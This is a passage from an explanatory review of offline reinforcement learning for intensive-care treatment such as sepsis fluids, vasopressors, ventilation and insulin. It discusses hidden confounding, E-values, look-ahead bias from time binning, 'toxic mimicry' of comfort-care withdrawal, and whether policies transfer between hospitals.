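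The team acknowledges that either the sepsis studies are at high risk of bias or the test is too noisy for long treatment courses. Either way, nobody can conclude that the studies are statistically sound. Shorter problems may be easier to assess. When the team limited the fluid-only data to five steps, weighting improved balance at all five.

Spear and colleagues also describe balance as a test for hidden confounding, but it cannot directly check variables missing from the chart. If severity were missing in the example above, every patient would appear to have a 50% chance of treatment, and 80% of the treated group would still be severe cases. Yet recorded variables unrelated to severity, perhaps age or sex, would look balanced. Passing the test therefore does not rule out unrecorded differences between the groups, although failing it is a clear warning.

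### How much hidden confounding would erase the benefit?

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple version, each patient's weight may be wrong by a factor of up to Γ in either direction. In the worst case, survivors count too much and deaths too little. An estimated survival of p could then be as low as

p / (p + (1 − p)Γ²)

Suppose a policy has an estimated survival of 85%, compared with 80% under standard care. The advantage could disappear once Γ reaches 1.19, meaning the weights are wrong by 19%. Errors multiply over successive decisions, so a 1% error at each of 18 steps compounds to about 20% (1.01¹⁸ ≈ 1.20). Very slight confounding at each decision could therefore account for a five-point improvement, which would be remarkable in sepsis. This is the worst case, in which every error favours the policy, and real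 errors would partly cancel out.

The *E-value* expresses sensitivity as a single number. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √( RR · (RR − 1) )

A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.4. A high E-value can be misleading, as Rhee's stroke study shows. The policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins at two points in a hospital stay. Even with two decisions, importance sampling had an effective sample size of only 0.21%, or about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

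The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). With an added penalty for early deterioration, the policy appeared to beat physicians by 0.0101 reward units (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37. Rhee then adjusted the reward by subtracting the outcome predicted from each patient's condition at admission. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). Rhee concludes that the original reward partly measured how ill patients were on arrival, and that the E-value does not test for this.

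The E-value of 18.37 is also less impressive than it looks. Rhee converted the gain to a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. A tiny benefit can therefore produce a large E-value if the estimate is precise, even though precision does not protect against confounding.

In theory, subtracting a prediction made before treatment should not change the comparison, because it lowers both policies' average value by the same amount. The drop suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, unless the new reward also changed the learned policy. The three-month comparison has another weakness, because the new reward also omitted extra terms for death and good recovery. A one-year comparison of 35,744 patients avoids that problem, and the advantage still fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove up to about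 27% of a real effect, which is too little to explain these drops.

### Asking doctors what would have happened

Doctors can supply some of the missing evidence. In 2023, Tang and Wiens proposed asking them to estimate the outcome of a treatment that a recorded patient did not receive. These estimates are known as counterfactual annotations. The method divides each patient's weight between the recorded treatment and the annotated alternatives, because adding the annotations as extra patients would distort the mix of patients in the data.

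In the vasopressor example, suppose doctors review 100 low-dose patients and estimate that they would have had an average survival of 60% on the high dose. If the calculation splits each reviewed patient's weight equally between the two doses, the reviews add the equivalent of 50 patients to the five recorded survivors on the high dose. The estimated survival on that dose falls from 100% to (5 + 30) / 55, or 64%.

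The result depends on how accurate the doctors' answers are. Doctors may know that three litres of fluid would harm a patient with failing lungs, even if the records contain no such case. But they disagree about the best vasopressor dose, and any mistaken belief they share will affect the result, as with learned rewards. The method is most useful for treatments that clinicians avoid for well-understood reasons.

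### What records can rule out

It is easier to detect a bad policy from past records than to confirm a good one. Suppose survival is 80% under standard care and an estimated 40% under a new policy, with an effective sample size of 25. The 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 21% to 59%, well below 80%, which is enough reason to stop the project until someone explains the result. Confirming a gain of two percentage points would take an effective sample size of more than 1,500, even if there were no confounding and the survival rate under standard care were known exactly.

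Some checks take very little effort. A developer can run the same evaluation on a random policy and a no-treatment policy, and if the learned policy doesn't score higher than both, there is no reason to test it on patients. An estimated value above the highest possible return must be wrong. Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that also covers support, confounding, agreement with a method outside reinforcement learning, and stability across subgroups. The checklist is based on one registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere.

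These checks can also reject a good policy if clinicians gave its recommended treatment mainly to the sickest patients. Narrower questions reduce the risk because more patient records can be used to answer them. If clinicians choose each of two treatments half the time, about 10,000 of 20,000 patients will have received the treatment the policy recommends for a single decision, but an average of only 0.08 will have received it for 18 decisions in a row. Doctors can also name the likely confounders of one decision more easily than those of an entire stay.

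## How does data preparation mislead training and testing?

Every method of judging a policy from past records assumes that the dataset pairs each treatment with the condition the clinician was responding to. Hospital records don't come paired this way, because monitors and nurses record measurements at irregular times and doctors change doses whenever they see a reason to. Researchers usually group these events into intervals of equal length, such as the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. This grouping is called *binning*. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had put their data on a regular time grid.

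### A drop in blood pressure on a four-hour grid

Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops suddenly at 09:00. The doctor starts norepinephrine at 09:10, and the pressure recovers. The readings, in mmHg, are invented.

| Interval | Hourly readings | Average | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 71, 70, 70, 69 | 70 | None |
| 08:00–12:00 | 68, 50, 66, 72 | 64 | Started at 09:10 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 73, 74, 74, 75 | 74 | Continued |

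The doctor responded to a pressure of 50. If researchers pair the summary of each interval with the treatment from the same interval, the dataset shows a patient with an average pressure of 64 who received norepinephrine. That average includes the readings of 66 and 72, which the drug helped to produce. Training on this pair introduces look-ahead bias, meaning the policy learns to choose a dose from information that did not exist when the doctor chose it.

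Data preparation can do much more harm than making a measurement less precise. Suppose 200 patients start an interval with low blood pressure, and clinicians give a vasopressor to half of them at random, so there is no confounding. Of the 100 treated patients, 70 respond to the drug, and 90% of those survive. The other 30 do not respond, and 40% of them survive, which brings the total to 75 survivors. The 100 untreated patients continue to have low blood pressure, and 60 survive. The drug therefore raises survival by 15 percentage points.

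Now suppose the state is the pressure at the end of the interval. The 70 responders count as patients with normal pressure. The low-pressure state then contains 30 treated patients, of whom 40% survived, and 100 untreated patients, of whom 60% survived. The drug appears to lower survival by 20 percentage points in the patients who need it, and a policy learned from these data would withhold it from them.

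Testing the policy on records prepared in the same way would not reveal the mistake. Importance sampling would estimate 70.5% survival under the policy, compared with 67.5% in the records, because it still counts the 70 responders as patients who had normal pressure all along. On the ward, nobody who arrived with low pressure would receive the drug, and 60% would survive.

### How common the error is

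Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo studied this misalignment in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the sepsis papers they examined contained the error, including some of their own. Tang began to suspect the problem after working on a sepsis paper as a graduate student in 2020.

The team also ran simulations based on clinical data. Policies trained with the timing error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. They did not change simulated mortality, while policies trained without the error reduced it by 8–10%. Because these deaths are simulated, the figures do not show that a corrected policy would save patients.

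To fix this, the team shifts the treatment index back by one step, so that each state is followed by the next interval's treatment. Sun and Tang (2025) state the rule in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Measurements from the interval between t_k and t_{k+1} form the state s_k, and the treatment given between t_{k+1} and t_{k+2} is the decision a_k made in that state. In the example of 200 patients, the state would then be measured before the drug was given. If their pressure was already low in the previous interval, the comparison would give the correct gain of 15 points.

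### Why the shift can reverse cause and effect

The patient whose pressure dropped at 09:00 is a harder case, because the drop and the doctor's response fall in the same interval. After the shift, the dataset pairs the norepinephrine with the earlier average of 70 and records 64 as the result. It now looks as if a patient with normal pressure received the drug and then got worse.

Frost and colleagues counted how often this happens in MIMIC-IV, using 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin infusions. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed within four hours by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. They also found 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction or a stop, with a median delay of eight minutes. More than 70% of the pairs fell within a single interval, so the shift would make the insulin change appear to come before the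 reading that prompted it.

The share is so high because the response times are short compared with the intervals. If an interval is equally likely to begin at any moment relative to the reading, a 14-minute response falls in the same one-hour interval as the reading 77% of the time, and an eight-minute response does so 87% of the time. With four-hour intervals, the figure for a 14-minute response rises to 94%. The faster a clinician reacts, the more likely the prepared data are to reverse the order of events.

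The count does not measure how much harm each reversal does. For example, if glucose had already been high in the previous interval, the shifted record would still show insulin following a high reading. Frost and colleagues also found that averaging hid many episodes of low and high glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

Averaging can mislead even without look-ahead. The doctor acted on a pressure of 50, but no average in the table is below 64, so the dataset omits the reason for the treatment. *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) treats this as a form of confounding that researchers create themselves. Schulam and Saria simulated a weight on a spring and made an intervention more likely when recent readings were low. When each interval covered 20 or 25 of the original time steps, part of the intervention's estimated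 effect had the wrong sign. The estimates were accurate at every interval length when the interventions did not depend on the readings.

### Keeping the original decision times

Schulam and Saria's solution was a model that works in continuous time. In reinforcement learning, the usual equivalent is a *semi-Markov* decision process, which records how long each decision lasted. If the next decision comes k time units later, the Q-learning update becomes

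Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ ρ + γᵏ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

ρ = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r_k

Here ρ is the sum of the discounted rewards earned while the decision was in force, and γᵏ discounts the value of the next state by the time that passed. If γ is 0.99 per hour and the next state is worth 60, that state contributes 59.4 when the next decision comes after one hour and 53.2 when it comes after 12. When every decision lasts one time unit, k is always 1 and the formula is the ordinary update.

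Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, applied this idea to warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. Patients come to the clinic at irregular intervals. Suppose each week with a safe test result earns a reward of 1, discounted by γ = 0.99 per week. A patient who stays safe for four weeks between visits has earned 3.94. A method that treats every visit as one equal step with one reward would count only 1, and would favour treatments that bring patients back more often. Of the seven studies in Frost and colleagues' review that had not put their data on a new time grid, three treated irregular visits as equal steps, and only one, also on warfarin, modelled the timing.

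Fatemi and colleagues built semi-Markov versions of three algorithms, including BCQ. In a simple simulated problem with variable timing, only these versions learned the best policy.

A weakness of the semi-Markov approach is that nobody observes the rewards between visits, so Fatemi and colleagues fill the gaps by linear interpolation. If a patient's clotting test gives 2.5 at two visits a month apart, interpolation fills in 2.5 for the whole month, even if the true value reached a dangerous level in between. The gaps are shorter in intensive care, where monitors record continuously.

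Shifting the treatment index removes look-ahead and takes very little work, so studies that bin their data have no good reason to omit it. But it cannot restore the order of events within an interval. Keeping the original decision times preserves that order, though it requires different algorithms and, for irregular measurements, networks that can process them without binning.

### A trial with 30 simulated patients

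Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes to test how much binning matters once a policy is in use. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems. The team assigned 18 of the 30 simulated patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children) to training, six to validation and six to testing.

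A program that had learned by treating simulated patients took the clinician's role. The team used a version from partway through training, at about 70–80% of its best performance, so that the offline methods had room to improve on it. This version made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, producing 10 million recorded steps.

The team then prepared the same data in four ways. One dataset kept the original decision times, and another split every decision into ten-minute steps. The other two averaged the data over two or four hours, using the shifted alignment. On each dataset, the team trained CQL, IQL and a network that imitated the recorded doses, repeating every experiment 50 times. All training used the semi-Markov update.

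With the original times, CQL and IQL clearly outperformed the program that produced the data. With two-hour averages, no method clearly outperformed it. With four-hour averages, every method did worse than the program, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on the original times.

Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original data, but on the binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. The method trains a second Q-function on the same distorted records as the policy, so it assigned high values to the policy's mistakes. A developer with only the binned records would have reported that the policies improved on the existing treatment, when at best they matched it.

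Splitting decisions into ten-minute steps preserved the order of events, and fitted Q-evaluation remained fairly accurate. But only IQL improved on the recorded treatment, and the improvement was modest. Frost and colleagues suggest that these policies learned to expect frequent chances to change the dose. An infusion of 0.05 units of insulin per minute delivers 0.5 units if the next decision comes after ten minutes, but 6 units if it comes after two hours.

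The policies did worse than expected even when they could make a decision every ten minutes. At that interval, a two-hour infusion became 12 separate decisions, which gave errors more chances to accumulate and move the patient into a state that was rare or absent in the training data.

The simulator differs from a hospital in ways that could make the effect look larger or smaller. Its policies received only glucose, the current insulin rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrate intake. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple state may suffer more from averaging than a full intensive-care record would. They drew the waiting times at random, regardless of the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians return sooner to a patient who is deteriorating. Binning also discards the information in that timing, so the loss in a hospital could be greater.

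Another limitation is that the policies trained on four-hour averages had to make decisions every ten minutes to two hours, never every four hours. Part of their poor performance may come from this mismatch rather than from the distorted records. They might perform less poorly in a ward that reviewed doses every four hours. But the four-hour grid comes from sepsis research, and a ward treating septic shock could not wait that long after a drop in blood pressure.

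### Would shorter steps be enough?

Sun and Tang list 13 sepsis studies, of which ten used only four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps and one used both. Shorter steps lose less detail, and researchers can adopt them without changing the algorithm. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using the shifted alignment and BCQ throughout. They scaled the dose levels to the step length so they could test a policy trained at one step length on records prepared at another.

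These results are for policies trained with a fixed estimate of the behaviour policy and tested on one-hour records. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so the estimated value can be read as a survival rate.

| Step used in training | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3% (94.1–98.0) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6% (94.0–99.4) | 26 |
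| 8 hours | 93.3% (91.6–96.4) | 50 |

Survival under standard care was 94.1%. Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best across their tests. The evidence for this is weak, because the intervals around the four policies' estimates overlap, and the four-hour policy has the highest estimate but the smallest effective sample. When they used a neural network to estimate the behaviour policy during training, the eight-hour policy had the highest estimate on the same records, with an effective sample size of only 16.

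Shorter steps also make evaluation harder. On the validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour records but only about 80 with one-hour records. An 18-step course on a four-hour grid becomes 72 steps on a one-hour grid. At 95% agreement per step, this would cut the expected number of full matches among 20,000 patients from about 7,900 to about 500. Agreement may be higher on a finer grid because doses often stay the same from one hour to the next, but it would have to reach almost 99% per step to keep the expected number at about 7,900.

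Sun and Tang tested every policy on binned records, so their comparison cannot show how much harm binning does. Frost and colleagues' results suggest that such tests can greatly overestimate how well a policy performs. Even with one-hour steps, a response that comes 14 minutes after its cause would usually fall in the same interval as that cause. Sun and Tang also excluded stays too short to appear in all four datasets, and they note that the policies' doses differed substantially from clinicians' doses.

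### When the records include comfort care

Even when the timing is accurate, hospital data often omit the end-of-life decisions that would explain why a treatment stopped. This gap also affected the policy of Nanayakkara and colleagues. Staff may withdraw vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care, often while the patient's lactate is very high. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and sepsis guidelines call for more support as it rises, but the records of these patients show less.

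In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao call it "toxic mimicry" when a policy copies such a pattern as if it were good treatment. They compared two policies trained on MIMIC-III with four-hour steps. One was a transformer trained to predict the clinicians' next dose from the patient's measurements and earlier doses. The other used CQL, did not receive earlier doses, and differed in several other ways.

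The main test replaced the lactate values in real patients' records with each of 15 levels, from low to extremely high, and left everything else unchanged. The second policy recommended steadily more fluid and vasopressor as lactate rose, reaching about 10% more at the top of the range. The imitating policy recommended about 15% less at moderate to high levels, but the reduction was smaller at the extreme.

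Another test lowered blood pressure alone, then lowered it while raising heart rate and lactate, a more dangerous combination that suggests failing circulation. The second policy increased the vasopressor more steeply for the combination. The imitating policy responded almost identically to both. On patients from MIMIC-IV, it gave less of the drug when all three measurements worsened than when only blood pressure fell.

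The imitating policy did better on the usual scores. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the other policy, and its value from fitted Q-evaluation was 65.3, compared with 63.4. A developer using either score to choose between them would have picked the imitating policy, which reduced treatment as lactate rose.

Comfort care is a plausible explanation, but the audit does not prove it. The data do not identify patients who received comfort care, so Ren and Liao could not remove them and check whether the pattern disappeared. The test also raises lactate while keeping every other measurement normal. This combination may not occur in real patients, and a network can respond oddly to it for reasons unrelated to end-of-life care. Ren and Liao acknowledge that the test assumes each measurement can change independently.

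Passing the audit is not evidence that a policy benefits patients either. A policy that gave more of every treatment to anyone with high lactate would pass the main test, even if the extra fluid filled the patient's lungs. Ren and Liao describe the audit as a safety screen that a policy should pass before clinicians test it with patients. It is useful for this because a doctor can read the result without knowing how the network works.

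### Why conservative methods do not correct these errors

Conservative methods measure support in the prepared dataset, so they can inherit errors from its preparation. In the look-ahead example, 130 of the 200 patients fall in the misaligned low-pressure state, and 100 of those 130 went untreated. Withholding the drug is therefore the best-supported choice, and BCQ would keep it. With two options and the uniform μ used earlier, CQL would make the error worse by raising the value of withholding by 0.35α and lowering the value of the drug by 1.17α. IQL learns only from recorded treatments, but the record contains the false state-treatment pairs. A guardian trained on the same data would also classify those pairs as familiar.

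Frost and colleagues' trial supports this, since CQL and IQL both failed on the binned data. Ren and Liao's second policy did use CQL, but they did not test the policy's components separately. Its training to imitate clinicians also gave decisions with an active dose 21 times the weight of decisions with almost no dose, which alone would discourage it from copying withdrawal.

When the training data include comfort care, conservatism can turn a correct policy into a harmful one. Suppose staff withdrew vasopressors in 60% of decisions in a very severe state, always as part of comfort care. None of those patients survived, while 20% of those who stayed on the drug did. With a reward of 1 for survival, ordinary Q-learning would recommend continuing the drug. CQL adds 0.17α to the value of withdrawal and subtracts 0.25α from the value of continuing. At any α above 0.48, it would recommend withdrawing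 the drug from every patient in that state, including those whose doctors and families still wanted full treatment.

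## Does a policy learned in one hospital work in another?

Two hospitals can produce different training data about the same kind of patient if one continues vasopressors for longer or labels comfort care in its records. A policy learned at one hospital can therefore reflect that hospital's treatment and record-keeping habits when used at another. *Transportability* is whether a conclusion about treatment in one population (the source) also holds in another (the target).

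Patient populations differ even between large academic hospitals. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) compared intensive-care patients in Utrecht with those in MIMIC-III, a dataset from Boston. Septic shock occurred in 31.3% of the Utrecht patients and 23.3% of the Boston patients, and the time until shock began also differed significantly. The study concerned a warning score, which only has to predict who will deteriorate. A treatment policy also has to reflect the effect of each treatment accurately, and it has to remain accurate after its own choices have changed the patients' condition.

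### Patients, responses and records

Suppose a vasopressor raises survival by 10 percentage points in patients with shock and lowers it by 5 points in everyone else. At the source hospital 60% of patients have shock, so treating everyone would raise survival by 4 points. At the target hospital only 20% do, and treating everyone would lower survival by 2 points.

Researchers can correct for this by weighting each source patient by that type's share of patients at the target divided by its share at the source. Patients with shock get a weight of 1/3 and the others a weight of 2, which gives the correct answer of −2. The weighting reduces precision, giving 1,000 source patients an effective sample size of 600. A policy that gives the drug only to patients with shock is right at both hospitals without any correction, although its average benefit falls from 6 points at the source to 2 at the target.

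Weighting fails if patients at the target hospital respond differently to treatment. If doctors there start the drug hours later, it might raise survival in shock by only 2 points, and the source records would not show this. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a randomised trial at the source hospital would not show it either, because randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the patients in the trial. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), a general statistics paper, warns that the unobserved change in response may be larger than the observed change in patients, but argues that the observed change can still help bound the unobserved one.

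Hospitals may also record the same patient differently. Some laboratories report lactate in mmol/L and others in mg/dL, so a mildly raised value of 2 in one hospital appears as 18 in another. A developer should notice the difference in units quickly, but it is harder to notice that one hospital measures lactate in every patient and another only in patients who worry the doctor, or that one database stores the dose ordered and another the dose given.

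The behaviour policy also differs between hospitals. This changes which treatments the data cover and why patients received them, though not what a drug does to a given patient. Some treatments may be unavailable at the target hospital, for example a ventilation mode that its machines lack.

*Causal Generalization of Continuous Treatment Effects under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out when researchers can carry the effect of a dose from one population to another. The comparison must be free of hidden confounding at the source. Every type of patient at the target must also occur at the source, and clinicians there must have given such patients the doses in question. The remaining condition is

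E_S[ Y(a) | x ] = E_T[ Y(a) | x ]

Here Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have on dose a, x is the patient's recorded characteristics, and S and T stand for the source and target hospitals. Patients with the same recorded characteristics must, on average, do equally well on the same dose in both hospitals.

These conditions apply to a single decision, but for a policy they would have to hold at every step, including in states that the policy itself produces. Zhao therefore regards how far a policy departs from past practice as a sign of how much of it remains untested. By that measure, the glucocorticoid policy of Zhang and colleagues was less tested in eICU than in MIMIC-IV, because it departed further from clinicians' decisions in eICU.

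### VentAI on two databases

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) reported an early result that seemed to show a policy could move between hospitals without performing worse. Their paper, *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, presented VentAI, which chooses breath volume, PEEP and oxygen every four hours during the first 72 hours of ventilation. They trained it by Q-learning on MIMIC-III, with 650 patient clusters and the 343 combinations of settings that DeepVent later used, and then tested it on eICU.

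| | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care units | 5 | 335 |
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2014–2015 |
| Periods of ventilation | 11,943 | 25,086 |
| Mean breath volume, ml/kg | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Mean SOFA score at admission | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Deaths in hospital | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Deaths within 90 days | 15.8% | Not available |

VentAI's estimated return was 83.3 on the first database and 84.1 on the second, compared with 51.1 for clinicians. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

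The comparison with clinicians is weaker than it looks because the 51.1 appears to come from MIMIC-III alone. In eICU, where 13.2% of patients died in hospital, the average return under standard care was 73.6 before discounting. That would cut VentAI's lead there from 33 points to about 10. The 51.1 is doubtful even for MIMIC-III. Peine and colleagues also report returns of 93.64 and 91.98 for their best policy, and leads of "22.6%" and "20.9%" over clinicians' observed care. If these percentages are differences in points, as seems likely from their other figures, the observed care had a return of about 71.

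The two values for VentAI also rest on different definitions of survival. eICU does not record 90-day deaths, so survival there meant leaving hospital alive. Using that definition in MIMIC-III would alone raise the return of standard care by more than 9 points.

There may also be a problem with the records, because the eICU patients had much lower organ-failure scores than the MIMIC-III patients but died in hospital more often. One plausible explanation is that eICU lacked some of the measurements and the score calculation treated the missing values as normal. VentAI assigned each new patient to the nearest MIMIC-III cluster, so it could have grouped patients with missing measurements with healthier ones.

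Both databases are American, and Peine and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply in other countries. In 2021, a transatlantic sepsis study by Roggeveen and colleagues tested a policy trained on MIMIC data on a database from Amsterdam. Off-policy evaluation favoured the policy over the doctors in both places, even though the patients and their treatment differed markedly between the two. This was a demanding test for its time, but it again relied on records of patients whom the policy had not treated.

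### How a second hospital can repeat the error

In the earlier example, half of a hospital's patients are sturdy, with 95% survival, and half are frail, with 65%, but the chart does not record which are which. Doctors give a drug that has no effect to 70% of the sturdy patients and 30% of the frail ones. Survival is then 86% with the drug and 74% without it, so the drug falsely appears to raise survival by 12 percentage points.

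If doctors at a second hospital choose which patients get the drug in the same way, off-policy evaluation will give the same 12 points there. At a hospital whose protocol gave the drug regardless of sturdiness, survival would be 80% in both groups, which would reveal the mistake. An external test is therefore most informative where clinicians choose treatments for different reasons, and it adds little where they choose the same way, even at a large hospital.

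VentPilot's external cohort at Mayo Clinic has this weakness, since patients who are easy to ventilate could produce an association between agreement and good outcomes at any hospital. Data preparation can also introduce the same errors at both hospitals. If a developer puts both databases on a four-hour grid, both will contain the same reversals of cause and effect. The choice of reward can hide problems too. Roggeveen and colleagues found some when they varied the reward, and repeating their first evaluation at another hospital might not have exposed them.

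"External validation" also covers quite different tests. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) used data from MIMIC-IV and then from 4,404 sepsis patients in Amsterdam. The Dutch database lacked two clotting measurements, carbon dioxide and a score for other illnesses, so the researchers trained a second reward model on the variables the two databases shared. They applied this reward model unchanged to the Amsterdam patients but retrained the treatment policies there. This tests whether the reward and the learning method carry over, but gives little evidence about whether the original policy would work in another hospital.

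*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* ran its two policies on MIMIC-IV without retraining. The gap between them widened, with the imitating policy scoring 0.10 on one audit and the other 0.01 (lower is better). But MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as the training data, so this tests the policies on later patients and newer records more than at a new site.

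### From intensive care to the emergency department

Hospitals can also move a policy between departments. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) addresses this case, which matters because sepsis treatment often begins before a patient reaches intensive care.

A policy trained in intensive care may not work in an emergency department because the patients differ. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive in an emergency department with low blood pressure. A litre of fluid restores the pressure in 700 of them, who go to an ordinary ward, and the other 300 go to intensive care. The intensive-care records then contain only patients in whom fluid failed. A policy trained on those records may learn that fluid seldom helps and recommend a vasopressor at once, which would be the wrong first step for most patients in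 the emergency department.

Conservative methods would not prevent this, because they keep the policy close to intensive-care practice. A check for unfamiliar patients might also miss it, because low blood pressure is common in both places. The two groups look alike in the records but respond differently to treatment, which violates the condition in the formula above. The policy would also have less information in the emergency department, where doctors make their first decisions before many laboratory results are back.

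### Changes in practice, including those the policy causes

A policy can also become outdated at the hospital that supplied its records. VentAI's largest change from standard care was recommending breaths of 5–7.5 ml/kg about three times as often as clinicians in MIMIC-III used them. Peine and colleagues expect a smaller benefit on newer data because doctors have since adopted gentler ventilation. The lower average breath volume in eICU is consistent with this, although its records come from different hospitals as well as different years. Official rules can shift practice at many hospitals at once. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, which concerns an American quality measure for sepsis care, warns that off-policy estimates may not hold as practice evolves.

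Random splits of a dataset hide changes over time, because patients from every year end up in both the training and test data. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones can reveal these changes. Zhao recommends that external tests also vary staffing, protocols, data systems and available treatments.

Once clinicians follow a policy, their decisions change the records used to train the next policy. In the vasopressor example, 95 of 1,000 patients received the medium dose and nearly all the others received the low dose. Suppose a policy recommends the low dose to everyone, and clinicians accept the advice in 90% of the cases where they would have chosen a different dose. The next 1,000 decisions would then include about 990 low doses and only nine or ten medium ones.

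The hospital would now need ten times as long to collect the same amount of evidence about the medium dose. Retraining BCQ on the new records with the same 10% cutoff would remove the medium dose from the list, because clinicians now give it only 1% as often as the low dose. But the medical evidence against the medium dose would be no stronger than before. Confounding would probably be worse, because the few patients who still received the medium dose would be those for whom a doctor had a reason to overrule the advice.

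If hospitals stored each recommendation, whether the clinician saw it and what the clinician then did, developers could separate decisions made with advice from those made without it. The records would still contain little about treatments the policy had discouraged. Where doctors consider two doses equally defensible, randomising between them would keep producing usable evidence.

### Checks before and after installation

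A hospital can begin with a local support check, which runs the policy on the hospital's past records without showing anyone the advice. For each recommendation, the check counts how many similar patients received that treatment at the source hospital and locally. A low count at the source means the policy's estimate was partly a guess. If the local count is low, the hospital has rarely given such patients the treatment and cannot evaluate it from its own records. The check can also expose unit errors or missing measurements, because these make many ordinary patients look unusual. It cannot detect hidden confounding or show whether patients who look the same respond differently.

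Counts alone do not show whether clinicians varied treatment enough for anyone to learn from it. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* tested whether adding recorded treatments improved predictions of how severe a patient's sepsis would become. Adding them made no significant difference in preliminary results, perhaps because clinicians treat similar patients so similarly. A hospital could run the same test on its own data, though a negative result could also mean the treatment has a small effect or the records are too coarse to show it.

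*Recalibration* adjusts predicted outcomes to match local ones. If a model predicts 80% survival under standard care and the hospital observes 70%, the developer can lower every prediction by 10 percentage points. This corrects a general error in the forecasts, but it does not change which treatment ranks highest or show whether a particular dose works better locally than it did at the source hospital.

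Retraining on local data can change how the doses rank, but a single hospital may have too few patients to rank them reliably. Suppose survival on the medium dose is 74% among 95 patients at the source hospital and 65% among 40 local patients. The local estimate is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Pooling all 135 patients gives a more precise estimate of 71%, but this is too high for local patients if they really do respond less well.

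Researchers have proposed several ways to borrow data more selectively. *Transfer Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) adapts a sepsis rule from the single hospital in MIMIC-III to the many hospitals in eICU. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested policies in simulators built from 20,943 intensive-care admissions, using three patient variables and five time steps. With 10,000 source courses, the policies performed almost identically regardless of how much target data they had, which suggests that borrowed data can make up for a small local sample. But the simulators would reproduce any confounding in the hospital records they were fitted to.

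*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) presents a method intended to avoid pooling data that should stay separate. The method starts from a causal diagram that marks each mechanism that may differ between sites, such as how doctors choose doses or how patients respond. Formal rules then determine whether the combined data from several sources are enough to work out a treatment's effect at the target site.

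The method needs additional variables to deal with hidden confounding, such as an instrument, which influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The doctor on duty might serve as an instrument if patients were assigned to doctors by chance and the doctors differed only in their dosing. The method then considers every possibility consistent with the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value.

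Liao and colleagues have so far supported this with proofs and numerical experiments, but have not tested it at a new hospital. The method also assumes that the diagram is correct. If clinicians fail to mark a real difference in how patients respond, the method can give a precise answer that is wrong for the target hospital.

Zhao advises monitoring recommended treatments, overrides, uncertainty, data quality and outcomes after installation, both overall and in subgroups. Changes in outcomes take much longer to detect than changes in recommendations. If mortality rose from 20% to 25%, a hospital with 20 sepsis patients a month would need about 530 patients, or more than two years, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the policy normally recommends the high dose in 1% of decisions and this rises to 5%, 200 decisions would contain about ten such recommendations instead of two. At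 18 decisions per patient, the same hospital makes 200 decisions in less than three weeks.

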